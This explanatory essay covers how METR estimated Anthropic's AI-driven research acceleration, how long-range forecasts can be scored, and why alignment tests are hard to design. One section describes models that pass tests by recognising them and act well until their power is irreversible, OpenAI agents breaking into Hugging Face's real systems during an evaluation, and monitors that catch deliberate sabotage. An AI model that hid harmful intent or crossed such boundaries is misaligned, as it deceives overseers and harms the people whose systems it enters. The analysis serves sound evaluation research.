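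METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, which is strong evidence that the models weren't ready to do this job alone. But a score of zero is a poor starting point for a trend, because a model's designs could go from hopeless to nearly useful and still score zero. A ten-point scale would show that improvement. METR's staff could also score human and AI designs without knowing which were which, as the maintainers did with patches. If they rejected most of the human designs too, the zero would partly reflect a very high standard.

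The philosophy task, where models fell short of people, is easier to repeat because researchers can run the same comparison on each new model. But people can misjudge an argument in the same way, and a model that learned to imitate them would do well without judging any better. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the move to more creative evaluations was welcome and that much more work was needed.

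### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

Research acceleration has no agreed unit. A company could count experiments, lines of code or improvements in its models, and each would produce a different result. Even with an agreed unit, measuring AI's contribution would require comparing the company's progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

In its study of Anthropic, METR measured progress with AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how steeply scores rose before and after October 2025:

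acceleration = slope after October 2025 / slope before October 2025

If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and have risen by 19 points a year since, the acceleration is 1.9, the ratio of the new pace to the old.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's estimate of 1.9 included three unreleased models better than anything Anthropic has made public. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's is higher because of data from newer unreleased models. Outside researchers can't reproduce METR's estimate by testing the public models.

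The next table adds results from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also believable |

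METR's overall range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only the statistical uncertainty of one analysis. The interval doesn't allow for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing or that the earlier period was unusual.

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the base period. METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, and it accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 36% higher than the index shows for that period, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

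That matches METR's figure when it includes every developer's models. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide.

The index also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR lists this focus as one reason it may be overstating the acceleration, but it has also seen signs that the index sometimes rises more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

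### Was AI the cause?

The acceleration might have come from Anthropic putting more into its research. METR is confident that computing power doesn't explain it. Anthropic used more computing power every year, but steady growth in computing power would produce steady growth in scores, and METR found that the growth of training compute had not sped up. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

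METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that is 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its earlier pace instead of 1.9 times, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AI's total contribution could be larger, because the earlier pace already includes the help AI gave before October 2025.

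Other evidence points to a speed-up but doesn't establish how large it is. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, though METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". People can also be wrong about their own speed, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial were.

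Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output, if each line of code is as useful and concise as before. He says others at METR disagree.

The result depends heavily on how much code contributes to research. Suppose research output grows with the square root of the amount of useful code, other things being equal. Eight times as much code then gives 2.8 times the output, or twice the output if each new line is only half as useful. If output grows with the fourth root instead, eight times as much fully useful code gives 1.7 times the output. Kwa would measure the speed-up more directly by recording how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand when they do a task with AI.

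### The evidence the public can't see

METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover much of the case for the 80% figure, so outsiders have more evidence for the acceleration itself than for its cause. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence.

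Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risk. That concern is reasonable, but the 80% figure remains just as hard to check, though it helps a little that METR took no payment for the work.

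The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, it said in a public report that it had not reached a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a value above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, but none of these measurements can distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the twofold threshold.

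### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

A forecasting question about 2040 may be clear, but the outcome needed to score the forecasts won't exist for years. In the meantime, forecasters can answer questions that resolve sooner, and those who do so accurately may deserve more trust about 2040. But short-range skill depends a lot on following the news and knowing how often things usually change, which may not help much with events 14 years away.

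Early results can also fail to separate forecasters who disagree sharply about the long run. Suppose Anna gives an invention a 5% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 20% chance by 2040, while Ben says 10% and 80%. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, Anna gave that result a 95% chance and Ben gave it 90%, so the evidence favours Anna by only 1.06 to 1. It would take many such questions to learn which of them to believe, and answering those questions would have to depend on the same kind of reasoning as the 2040 forecast.

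Old forecasts provide some direct evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political predictions, wrote with Dan Gardner in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years and found that the rate of decline varied by topic. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

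This last result is encouraging for short-range questions, because it suggests that early performance can show which long-range forecasts to distrust. However, the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and faster-changing subjects would probably be harder to forecast.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasters without waiting for the answer. Forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and are scored on how close they get. The groups can't talk to each other, so the best way to guess the other group's answer is usually to think hard about the question itself. On questions with known answers, the researchers found that this worked about as well as scoring people on the truth.

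The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that everyone can be wrong together. If the other group's median is 10% and the true chance is 40%, someone who says 40% gets a very poor score, so anyone who spots a common mistake has a reason to repeat it. Reciprocal scoring rewards effort and discourages eccentric answers, but agreement between the groups doesn't prove that they are right.

### The alignment test that nobody can run

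Testing directly whether an AI system would abuse great power would require giving it that power, and people might be unable to stop it if it failed the test. Evaluators therefore use shorter, safer substitutes. They place a model in a simulated company and leave an opportunity to steal or sabotage, or they give it a small amount of real authority that they can take back.

A failure in such a test can be informative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody needed to give the agents control of anything important to learn that they would cross a boundary. Such an incident doesn't show how often they would do so elsewhere, or what they would do with much more power.

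A pass is much weaker evidence, because a model that intends to misuse power has a reason to behave well until it has some. Let q be the probability, before the test, that a model would abuse power, and let r be the chance that such a model passes anyway. If a safe model always passes, then:

P(would abuse power | pass) = q·r / (q·r + 1 − q)

Suppose the probability q that a model is dangerous is 10% before testing, and that a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model passes 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability to 2.2%. If a dangerous model passes 90% of the time because it usually recognises tests, a pass lowers the probability only to 9.1%.

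More tests may not help. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, and safe models always pass. If a dangerous model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 50 passes in a row would reduce that probability to about 0.06%. But if 90% of dangerous models recognise every test and pass, while the other 10% never recognise one and fail, the probability falls to 9.1% after the first pass and stays there however many tests the evaluator adds. She would then need a different kind of test, but she would rarely know which of these situations she was in.

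Some useful questions can be answered without knowing a model's goals. A model that can't carry out an essential step of an attack can't complete the attack alone. METR relied partly on this kind of argument in May, when it criticised Anthropic's evidence about automated research but still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe, citing evaluations and other evidence that the model couldn't automate the key work. This kind of argument stops holding as models improve, and tests can miss an ability that better prompting would reveal.

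Evaluators can also assume that the model is hostile and measure how often their safeguards stop it. In one exercise, they instruct a model to sabotage a project and count how often a monitoring system notices. If it catches 95 of 100 attempts, they can estimate how reliably it detects that model's sabotage without knowing the model's real intentions, but they still don't know how it would perform against a stronger model that chose when to attempt sabotage.

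Another option is to train a harmful goal into a small model on purpose and see whether investigators can find it. The developer knows what the goal is, so this creates a target measure where none existed. But a deliberately trained goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Developers can increase a system's real authority in small steps and check at each step whether it behaves as the earlier tests predicted. This is probably better than one large jump, but it leaves the final step untested, because a model that behaves well only until its power is irreversible would pass every reversible step.

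### Working without a target

One way to check a proxy without its target is to compare it with others that are likely to be wrong for different reasons. If four measures each have a typical error of σ and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of half that. With k measures whose errors have a correlation of ρ, it is:

typical error of the average = σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the correlation ρ between the measures' errors is 0.5, averaging four measures reduces the error by only 21% compared with using one, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 29%. Code counts, staff surveys and capability scores may all exaggerate research acceleration when AI gets better at coding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would trade for three more months of coding agents. It reports median answers of 30% of their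 team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Asking about a trade may discourage casual answers, but nobody had to give anything up, and the researchers could still be wrong about how much the agents help.

A forecaster can also back-test a method by hiding recent data and predicting it from older data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. At METR's original doubling time of 207 days, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of a little over three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 5 hours. Changes to the task suite make the comparison rough, but someone using that trend for a five-year forecast should have widened the error bars considerably. A successful one-year back-test wouldn't have proved much about five years, and forecasters can try many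 methods and publish only the one that happened to pass.

If a developer must decide before better measurements are available, it can act while its estimate is still below the danger line. The size of that margin should be based on the known errors. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, and the top of its interval is 2.8, or 1.47 times the estimate. With the same relative uncertainty, a company that wanted to keep the top of its interval below 2 would have to act when its estimate reached about 1.36. The 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 is well above that. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic's line concerns acceleration caused by AI and the 1.9 includes other causes. A margin based on statistical error also can't account for a proxy that measures the wrong thing, and a margin wide enough to do so might require the company to act all the time.

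Researchers can write down their predictions before they see the results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because he gave numbers, readers could see that METR's estimate was well above them, even if the two measures aren't identical.

Such predictions are most useful when they separate rival explanations. If Anthropic's research has doubled in speed, its models should also improve faster on messy work that the company hasn't trained them for. If the company has only become better at raising benchmark scores, its models should improve on that work at the old pace. Researchers could choose the tasks, the judges and the size of difference that would count, and publish these choices before the next model is ready. They would still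 be testing one proxy against another, and supporters of the explanation that predicted wrongly could blame the choice of tasks.
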